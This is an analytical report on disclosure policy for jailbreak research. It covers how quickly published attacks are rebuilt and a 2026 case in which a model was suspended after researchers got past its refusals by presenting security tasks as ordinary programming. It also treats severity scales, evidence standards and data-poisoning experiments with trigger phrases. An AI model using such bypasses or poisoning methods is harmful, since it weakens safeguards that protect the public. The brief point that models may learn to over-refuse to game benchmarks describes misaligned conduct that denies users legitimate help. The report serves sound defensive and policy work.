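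These results suggest that withholding one more jailbreak of a weak model prevents little misuse, since a capable attacker can easily find another. Withholding an attack on a well-defended model matters more, because the attacker may not have another that works. Researchers who break the strongest safeguards therefore have the best reason to keep the details secret.

The idea behind an attack may also stay useful for longer than the exact prompt. Timm's team took most of its techniques from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but adapted them. It expected widely shared prompts to work less well because companies block them, and the underlying ideas to still work in a new form. If so, withholding the exact prompt is most valuable in the weeks before companies block it, but a description of the idea may help skilled attackers for much longer.

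Once a paper has explained an attack, others can rebuild it without having to rediscover it. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 published attacks as working programs in an average of 28 minutes, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the paper alone. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published figures. This difference is small partly because gaps above and below the published rates cancelled out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The eight attacks rebuilt without code fell short of their published rates by about 4.5 points on average.

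Having the original code still helped. When the team rebuilt five attacks with and without it, the attacks succeeded on average 86.3% of the time with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The gain from having the code ranged from about 5 to 49 percentage points and tended to be larger for attacks that needed more complicated software. Withholding code can therefore make a copied attack considerably weaker, but an attack that works two times in three is still useful to someone who can try again.

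The experiment shows that withholding code alone gives weak protection, but it covered only papers that described their methods and reported results on one of two public sets of requests. It did not test what happens when authors also withhold the method, as Maple and colleagues did, or measure how long an outsider would take to discover an attack without a paper.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a review of research on attacks against language-processing systems, found that 36% of the peer-reviewed papers in its sample had no usable public code. It warned that attackers could benefit while defenders spent time rebuilding the work. AI agents can now do most of the rebuilding, so missing code delays both attackers and defenders only briefly.

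Published attacks also tend to become less effective as developers release new models. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran all 30 attacks under the same conditions and found that they succeeded 74.5% of the time on average against GPT-4o, one of the models researchers had most often tested them on, and 29.5% of the time against the later GPT-5.1. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one succeeded 94% of the time, so an attack is not safe to release just because it is old. Barton-Cooper likewise found that some companies' new models were still vulnerable to the jailbreak he had reported.

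### What attackers do when software exploits become public

Nobody has comparable records of jailbreak misuse, but security researchers have studied attacks on software for decades. Most of the older work found that publication makes attacks happen sooner. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) estimated that disclosure and patching both increased the frequency of attacks in the short run, according to a summary in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). A patch can have this effect because attackers compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed.

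Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with those they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the systems at risk. Course notes for Temple University's *MIS 9003* summarise a study with similar results in which the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers used the fully disclosed flaws earlier and more intensively, but for less time. If jailbreaks follow that pattern, *h* × *R* overstates the benefit of withholding, because withholding would only delay some of the misuses it counts as averted.

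Kenna Security's commercial study *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) examined exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw. It covered almost 60,000 software flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with data on repairs from nearly 500 organisations. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code and under 3% of the rest. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without.

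Much of this difference could arise because researchers write exploit code for the flaws most worth attacking. Kenna's comparison of release dates is more informative. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when it came out afterwards. Early release did not speed up repairs, which took 63 days on average, compared with 53 when the code came out after the patch. Tools for detecting the attacks also arrived later. Kenna concluded that early release harms defenders.

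That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Kenna didn't randomly assign which exploits came out early, and flaws whose exploit code appears before a patch may be more dangerous or harder to fix in the first place. Kenna also sells software for managing such flaws. Still, the results don't support the hope that publishing working code before a fix will make users safer by forcing them to act.

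More recent evidence suggests a weaker link between published code and attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 26 other large firms outside China. The number of flaws disclosed in the Glasswing firms' products rose by at least two thirds, and so did the number with public exploit code. But the number that attackers used within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month.

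Mosk notes that one would expect this if attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best return. The same could be true of jailbreaks. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak gains little from a second, so a new paper may change which jailbreak people misuse without increasing misuse much.

The numbers are small, however, so Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The study also didn't compare similar flaws with and without exploit code, so it can't show how publishing the code affects attacks on any one of them. Vendors kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before, but developers won't fix every jailbreak that quickly. Attackers need time and skill to turn a software flaw into a working operation, even with sample code, but someone can try a published jailbreak prompt in a minute. Attackers' limited capacity may therefore restrain the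 misuse of jailbreaks much less.

Attackers often don't learn of a flaw from its publication. They are known to have used 221 of the flaws disclosed in the Glasswing firms' products between January 2024 and March 2026, and 57% of those were already in use by the day of disclosure. Keeping the details secret for longer would not have prevented those attacks from starting.

The dates behind such findings are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined public records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks and found a dated public exploit for only 36.4%. For almost two thirds of the flaws, the earliest recorded date of an attack was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. They also found that one data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the attack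 dates in their first measurement. Such an error would make attacks seem to follow publication even if none had occurred.

### Tracing misuse to a published jailbreak

The most direct evidence would be a case of someone causing harm with a jailbreak from an academic paper. Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone actors have used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, that terrorist groups have used them in combat and daily operations, and that states have used them in cyberattacks. These reports show that misuse is a real danger, but Timm and colleagues don't connect any of them to a published jailbreak.

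It would be hard to trace a criminal's use of a jailbreak to a published paper. People share and reword jailbreaks on forums, so a prompt found in a criminal's account could have come from a paper, another user or the criminal's own experiments. If the criminal used an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators may never see a record of it. A lack of traced cases would therefore be only weak evidence that publication is safe.

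The companies that host models are in the best position to measure *h*. They could count how often users send a published prompt, or close variants of it, in the weeks before and after a paper appears. They would have to separate misuse from the many researchers and curious readers who try the prompt once, and they would miss heavily reworded versions. Even a rough count would be better than the invented figure of 10 a day. Without one, researchers have to guess *h*, the number that matters most in deciding whether to publish or withhold an attack.

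### Keeping test prompts out of training

Benchmark organisers also use secrecy to prevent overfitting, which would be a concern even if no attacker ever read their prompts. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can tune a model to score well with a public judge as well as on public prompts. A model might even learn to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak, including harmless requests, which would make it seem more resistant but less useful.

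They cite BenchRisk, an assessment of AI benchmarks, which found that most public benchmarks remain useful for very little time. They use this finding to argue for withholding their attacks, but they do not measure how much training on public prompts has raised any model's score. It is therefore uncertain how much such training inflates scores on jailbreak tests, although companies that compete on published rankings have an obvious incentive to do it.

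The delay model doesn't apply to prompts kept secret to protect a benchmark's scores. If an outsider discovers the same jailbreak, attackers can use it, but developers still don't know which requests the benchmark contains. Once the organisers retire a set of prompts, they no longer need to keep it secret for the sake of the scores and can publish whatever is harmless. A jailbreak that still works may need to stay secret for longer. Authors who give both reasons for withholding prompts should say which applies to each, because a mild prompt might need to stay secret only until the next edition.

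The two reasons can also conflict, because researchers should tell the developer exactly what worked to prevent misuse, but as little as possible to keep a test fair. The full report that FAR.AI gave frontier companies helps them repair their models but also lets them train on the attacks in the test. A company that hosts its own model receives every test prompt anyway. If its next model does well on the same prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become safer in general or has only learned those prompts.

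Organisers can reduce this problem by changing the prompts. Maple and colleagues point to JBDistill, a benchmark that generates new prompts to replace old ones, and SORRY-Bench, which restricts access to its dataset and numbers each version. FAR.AI could also draw a new sample for each edition, since its techniques combine into more than 100 million variants. However, a model's score could then rise because the new prompts may be easier. Organisers can check for this by running both samples on an open-weight model that has not changed.

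## What happens when governments act on attacks the public cannot inspect?

Twice in 2026, the US government acted on attacks that the public could not examine. In June, it restricted a commercial AI model because of an unpublished jailbreak report. In December, it urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their cryptography sooner, partly because AI companies had found weaknesses that nobody would describe in public.

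### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company left a safety margin by setting these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

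Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable 5's refusals. They asked several Claude models to check for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming work. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, takes this description from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report.

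Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Amazon's chief executive met officials including the Treasury secretary. The officials decided to block access, and President Trump approved.

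Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic, from using either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

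On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

### Who had seen the evidence

| Stage | Who had seen evidence | What others had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 June, before the directive | Amazon's researchers and the officials who received their report | Nothing public |
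| 12 June, the directive | Anthropic, which had heard officials describe a jailbreak and had read a report it believed they were relying on | Anthropic's account of both |
| By 13 June | Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request | Her description of it |
| By 30 June | Anthropic, Amazon and the government, which had reviewed the report together | Anthropic's summary and a brief statement from the commerce secretary |

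In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" by 12 June. But the company also said it had reviewed a report that it took to be the basis for the directive. It therefore knew roughly what the accusation was, but had to guess whether the government had anything else.

Neither Amazon nor the government gave the public a technical account in June. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment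 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That statement doesn't explain why the government approved the model.

Amazon's credibility was a good reason to take the report seriously, especially since its investment gave it an incentive to stay quiet. But a skilled and honest team can report a real bypass that helps attackers very little.

It is also unclear how many teams had found a jailbreak. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken the model, while Axios reports only that the other companies called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, officials had heard the same evidence six times.

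### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

In the dispute, the claim that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard was confused with the claim that the bypass gave uplift, meaning it let someone do more than existing tools allowed.

To show a bypass, researchers must first show that the model refuses the plain request, and Amazon's test, as Moussouris describes it, included such a refusal. But Moussouris denied that any jailbreak had occurred, according to Techzine. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask and that the model was meant to help with such work. However, Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to refuse some harmless work as a safety margin, so a person could bypass the safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous. By 30 June, Anthropic called Amazon's technique "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards" and classed it as minor because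 it reached only into that margin.

To show uplift, someone has to give the same task to other tools. Anthropic did this and found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, which Anthropic omitted from its statement of 12 June. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on that task could write the same demonstration.

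This is the right kind of evidence, and it counts strongly against the idea that Amazon's demonstration itself gave attackers something new. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could do elsewhere. If every model finds every flaw in a test, the test is too easy to show which model is best. Some of the flaws were already public, so the models might have learned about them in training. If the same rewording also worked on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, it would give considerable uplift even though the demonstration gave none. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't report any trial on harder code, the number of tries, or how much help the weaker models received.

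A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. Testers would give the same code to Mythos 5, to a weaker model, and to Fable 5 with and without the technique, allowing each the same number of tries. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 only with the technique, that would justify the government's alarm.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in its finding, because its newest products were off the market and Fortune (2026) put its private valuation at roughly $1 trillion. Anthropic also chose the comparison models, ran them and reported the results. The results may still be right, and anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the comparison on the publicly available models.

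Moussouris's support is useful but limited, because Anthropic had asked her to read the report, and reading a report is a weaker check than running the test. According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than a hundred security experts also called for an end to the ban. Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to have read the report. If so, the others were judging the policy without having seen the evidence.

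The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the most important outside test. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so it had no reason to favor Anthropic. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But this account comes from Anthropic's post, which gives no figures and describes their view of the safeguards only in general. It doesn't confirm the comparison with weaker models or rule out a serious gap. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

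The end of the suspension doesn't show who was right either. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. But Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about uplift, the new classifier took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, which may be partly why officials lifted the controls.

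Officials could reasonably have wanted a short pause before anyone had measured uplift, because a serious jailbreak of a very capable model might do harm within days. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access itself, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. But a rough test of uplift doesn't take weeks. Anthropic reported on the day of the directive that other public models could find the flaws. If CAISI had repeated that comparison and published the result, the public would have had a reason for the suspension or for ending it. CNAS has since proposed a standing federal process for reproducing reported jailbreaks.

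### The cryptographic weaknesses

The December case began with two discoveries that many people confused with each other. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards designed to resist quantum computers. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers could read the research and within days judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

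On 2 December, US officials revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected cryptography already in use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA release that described the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, as "a significant threat". Also on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", an assessment they had reached in consultation with the companies that made the discoveries.

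Both descriptions can be true, since a weakness may be serious for secrets that must be kept for decades and harmless to a bank customer this week. Without details, readers couldn't tell whether that was the explanation. Rumours spread, and Bitcoin fell sharply. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the companies involved and said the weaknesses "have always existed". They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House promoted their statement alongside one from the director of national intelligence.

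### What a second confirmation adds

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the main claim two days earlier. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC doesn't sell AI models, and it is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency with its own codebreakers. Its confirmation makes it much less likely that the companies had exaggerated a mistake or misread a model's output. No comparable body publicly confirmed the central claims about Fable 5.

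The NCSC was less independent of the US government. Whitehouse said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. In the remarks Martin reports, Whitehouse didn't explain whether British mathematicians had worked through the attack themselves or accepted an American assessment. A British check of the mathematics would be stronger evidence, because it could expose an error the Americans had missed.

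The two companies may also have confirmed each other's work. They said their researchers had "separately" found weaknesses, but did not say whether both had found the same one. If both had, each discovery would support the other. It would also suggest that a third laboratory could find the weakness soon, which would make secrecy less useful and the move to new cryptography more urgent. If they found different weaknesses, each claim depends only on the company that made it and whoever has checked its work.

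Other experts' public silence is not further confirmation of the danger. As Soghoian understands it, people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak, so a briefed cryptographer who thought the danger was overstated might be unable to say so.

### What the public still cannot judge

Even a valid attack may be impractical. Cryptographers often call a system "broken" when an attack takes less work than its design promised, even if no computer could finish it. For example, a common kind of 256-bit elliptic-curve key should take about 2^128 steps to break. An attack that needed 2^100 steps would be roughly 270 million times faster but still impractical, while one that needed 2^60 would be within reach of a well-funded organisation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*,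 points out that neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the discoveries merely weaken the affected systems or defeat them completely. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports experts saying that there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption, but that is partly because nobody has released the evidence.

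Outsiders have also had to guess which systems are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the NSA's guidance and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA, another common system, might be safe as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing and told people to assume that both were affected. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance told operators to remove methods "not approved for government use". Valsorda's inference is uncertain because a method could be unapproved under an older rule.

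The secrecy harms defenders less than it might, since the main remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, whichever system is weak. But they still have to decide how quickly to move, and organisations with inside knowledge have set very different dates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The NCSC has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. These organisations face different risks, so both dates may be sensible, but a hospital or a small bank can't tell which example to follow. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems down.

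It is also uncertain who will be allowed to investigate further. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a first look at significant findings. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

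A first look at a weakness could help the NSA protect American systems before attackers learn of it. It could also let the agency use the weakness against foreign targets, which would give it a reason to delay telling everyone else. Requiring a clearance would make independent checks harder, because many academic cryptographers, including most outside the United States, would probably not have one.

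## What evidence should an attack paper give at each level of hazard?

When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, officials and companies had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Several organisations have since described how they would grade one, mostly for companies and officials. Authors can use the same ideas to decide how much to publish, but they also have to give readers a reason to believe claims whose supporting details are withheld.

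### Three ways to grade the hazard

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned to the public. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its partners on the scale included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had led to Fable 5's suspension.

The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one before. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

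- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

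The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and records CJS-0. Unreliable answers reduce the gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the good ones. Graders can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if one answer is exceptionally dangerous, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

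Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would provide no gain today, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A severity grade therefore needs a date, since the gain depends on what other tools attackers have at the time.

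Adding the scores can rank a technique that gives attackers expert-level help below one that helps them only slightly. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A public trick that helps only slightly, but is broad and easy to use, could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives expert-level help on a few tasks might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Graders could correct this by raising the secret technique's hazard level, but only if they notice the problem.

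The scale is also awkward for deciding whether to publish, because publishing the paper can itself raise the grade. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public. Authors should score their attack as if the paper were already out.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many subjects. Depth is whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent. The "unlocks" axis measures how dangerous the resulting content or ability is, and diffusion measures how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

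For release decisions, Maple and colleagues recommend considering how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether attackers can exploit it at scale, whether anyone can patch it and what might follow from its release. For each hazard in their benchmark, they also considered whether the harm could be undone and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. If materials are the main obstacle, a jailbreak that supplies only information is less dangerous.

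| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm could it enable? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Severity and downstream consequences |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | No separate factor |
| How easily can people get it and use it? | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion | Scalability |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate factor |
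| Does it work on other models? | No separate axis | Tested in the proposed government process, but not an axis | Transferability |
| Can anyone fix it? | A reason to raise the level | Affects the response, but not an axis | Patchability |

All three consider how much harm an attack could enable and how easily it could spread. The main difference is that only Maple's team treats whether anyone can fix the attack as a standard factor. Leaving this factor out matters more to an author deciding how long to keep a prompt secret than to a company deciding how urgently to respond.

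None of them scores the strength of the evidence separately, so a grader could rate an attack as critical based on a success rate from a faulty judge. They also leave out how much publication would help defenders. None fits prompt injection well, because they focus on what a user can get from a model, whereas hidden instructions usually harm the user.

### A government process for reported jailbreaks

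CNAS wants the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to run a standing process for jailbreak reports. The two agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and grade the risk. They would then share the findings within government and authorise public disclosure. The government's response would range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access, depending on the grade. The agencies would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

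Reproducing the attack and testing other models would have settled much of the dispute over Fable 5. The proposal is less clear about publication. It sets no time limit for authorising disclosure, although the NSA may have reasons to delay, and it doesn't specify whether researchers who never submitted a report would need permission to publish.

The White House has since finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, August 2026). Such tests can measure what a model can do, but grading a jailbreak also requires finding out how much of that ability the jailbreak makes available.

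### Evidence that does not give away the attack

Maple and colleagues suggest that public reports can include overall results, system versions, broad attack categories, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. This list is a good start, but they were writing about benchmarks, which compare many models. A paper about one attack also has to show that the attack caused the result and that the result matters.

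A paper can include all eight items below without publishing the attack prompt. The last column shows whether each item comes from existing recommendations or practice, or was added here because of errors found in earlier studies.

| Evidence | Error it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and test date | A second team tests a different model and wrongly concludes that the attack never worked | Maple and colleagues recommend publishing versions and keeping timestamps for reviewers |
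| Success rate for the plain requests, with as many tries as the attack | The attack gets credit for answers the model would have given anyway | Maple and colleagues use a paired baseline; equal tries are an addition |
| Results on fresh requests, which someone else picks after the authors have finished the attack | The authors report only requests that suit their attack | Addition |
| Number of tries per request and the rule for counting a success | Extra tries look like a better attack | Addition |
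| How often the judge misses successes and flags failures | Useless replies count as successes, or real successes go uncounted | Maple and colleagues recommend measuring judge error for every release |
| An interval for each rate | Readers mistake chance for a real difference | Maple and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty |
| The same tasks given to existing tools | A bypass looks like uplift | Anthropic's capability-gain axis |
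| A disclosure log | A repaired model makes a true claim look false, or a temporary secret becomes permanent | Addition |

Authors are most likely to skip the comparison with existing tools, because it takes more work and may make their result less impressive. They should give the other tools the same number of tries and the same amount of human help as the jailbroken model. They should also state whether the people judging the answers were experts or beginners. Anthropic's draft gives the highest score to help that would speed up an expert in cybersecurity. In other fields, help that turns a beginner into a competent attacker may be the greater danger.

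A useful disclosure log lists whom the authors told, when they told them and what material they sent. It records each reply, any fix, and what is being withheld and until when. If a second team later finds that the attack fails, it can use the dates to check whether the company had changed the model in the meantime. Dated entries are more informative than a statement that the authors "followed responsible disclosure".

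Even these items can help an attacker a little. A high success rate next to a model's name shows which model to attack, and a comparison with existing tools may point to a good substitute. For a severe attack, authors could name the model only to reviewers until the company has fixed the vulnerability. They could also report how many tasks the other tools completed without saying which tool was best.

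An author could invent all eight items or make an honest mistake in any of them. As the hazard rises and fewer people can see the attack, it matters more that someone outside the team has run it.

### What should replace public code

Partnership on AI thinks researchers should publish as openly as possible in most cases. For the rest, it describes several kinds of restricted release. Under "delayed release", authors wait to publish until they are satisfied that protections are in place. Under "timed release", they announce a publication date in advance. They can also make release depend on an outside event, or set dates for reconsidering the decision.

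A timed release is usually better for a fixable attack, because authors who promise only to publish when it is safe can delay indefinitely. The table combines these options with controlled access and outside replication. The three levels are a synthesis, and no organisation has adopted them as a standard.

| Attack | What the public gets | What replaces public code | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
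| Low hazard, or fixed on every model it seriously affected | The eight items, prompts, code and any replies that are safe to print | Nothing, because the code is public | Partnership on AI's preference for openness |
| Real hazard that the affected companies can fix | The eight items and the class of method now; the prompts and code on a stated date | Reviewers run the attack in confidence before the paper appears | Partnership on AI's timed release; the compulsory run is an addition |
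| Severe hazard, or a real hazard on models that nobody can patch | The eight items, without details that lead attackers to a vulnerable model | An outside team replicates the attack before publication and issues a short public report; approved researchers can make later checks; the authors set a date to review the secrecy | Maple and colleagues' controlled access and CNAS's reproduction step; the requirement to replicate first and the public report are additions |

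An attack that nobody can patch belongs in the last row only if it also gives people a dangerous ability they would not otherwise have. If a jailbreak only makes an open-weight model write rude poems, the paper can include everything, even though no fix exists.

A claim that an attack has been fixed also needs evidence. CNAS argues that every model remains vulnerable in principle, because it learns only an approximate boundary between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Before authors move an attack to the first row, someone should test whether reworded versions still work.

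The rows have no corresponding CJS levels because that scale is still a draft and covers only cybersecurity. For now, authors have to judge the hazard themselves and explain their reasons. If they can't decide between two rows, they should start with the stricter one, since they can release a prompt later but can't take it back once it's public.

### An invented paper

Suppose a team finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model, A, to search software for flaws that A's safeguards should stop it from finding. After the team commits to the attack, an auditor picks 200 fresh tasks. A attempts each task once with the jailbreak and once without it.

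The judge counts 90 successes with the jailbreak and 14 without it. The rates are 45% (with a 95% interval from 38% to 52%) and 7% (4% to 11%). People label a sample of both sets of replies and find that the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. Rearranging the formula for the reported rate gives an estimate of the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures flagged) / (share of successes caught − share of failures flagged)

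For the jailbreak, this is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 47%. For the plain requests, it is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 2%, so the jailbreak defeats the safeguard.

Specialists then read all 90 flagged replies and confirm 85. They give those 85 tasks to scanners and other public models, which complete 73. The remaining 12 tasks, or 6% of the original 200, are the evidence of uplift. If none of those 12 flaws could cause a catastrophe, the paper belongs in the second row, because A's developer can try to fix the model.

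The same prompt also works on an open-weight model, B. The attack on B is low in hazard because B is weaker and finds only flaws that existing tools can find. The team still can't publish the prompt to prove its result on B, because readers could use it on A. When several models share a weakness, a team should handle the prompt according to the strictest row that applies to any of them.

The team tells A's developer on 1 March and sets 1 June as the release date. Reviewers run the attack confidentially in March, while it still works, and the paper appears in April without the prompt. On 10 May the developer announces a fix. The auditor picks 200 new tasks and tries the original jailbreak and several reworded versions. The judge flags 11 replies to the original jailbreak, about the 10 expected from its 5% false-positive rate, and a specialist finds no real success among the 11. If the reworded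 versions also fail and no other hosted model is vulnerable, the team can publish the prompt and code on 1 June.

If B had also completed the 12 difficult tasks, the paper would move to the last row, because no developer could repair the copies that people had already downloaded. An outside team would replicate the attack before publication, and the authors would set a date, perhaps a year later, to check whether ordinary tools had caught up. If they had, the capability gain would be close to zero, as with Log4Shell today, and the authors could publish the prompt even though nobody had fixed B.

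### Attacks on training data

In data poisoning, attackers tamper with a model's training data instead of prompting the finished model. They add examples that make it misbehave later, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. Researchers can test this openly by training a small model to do something harmless, such as switching languages when the phrase appears, and publishing the data so that anyone can repeat the whole experiment on their own computers.

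The baseline for such a test is a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. The authors should train several models of each kind, because training runs can turn out differently by chance.

A successful replication on a small model may still be weak evidence about a large one. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents are enough to corrupt a model trained on a million documents, and an attacker wants to corrupt one trained on a billion. The attacker needs a million poisoned documents if the attack depends on their share of the training data, which was 0.1% in the small model, but only 1,000 if it depends on their number. The small experiment fits both explanations, although the second would require one-thousandth as many poisoned documents.

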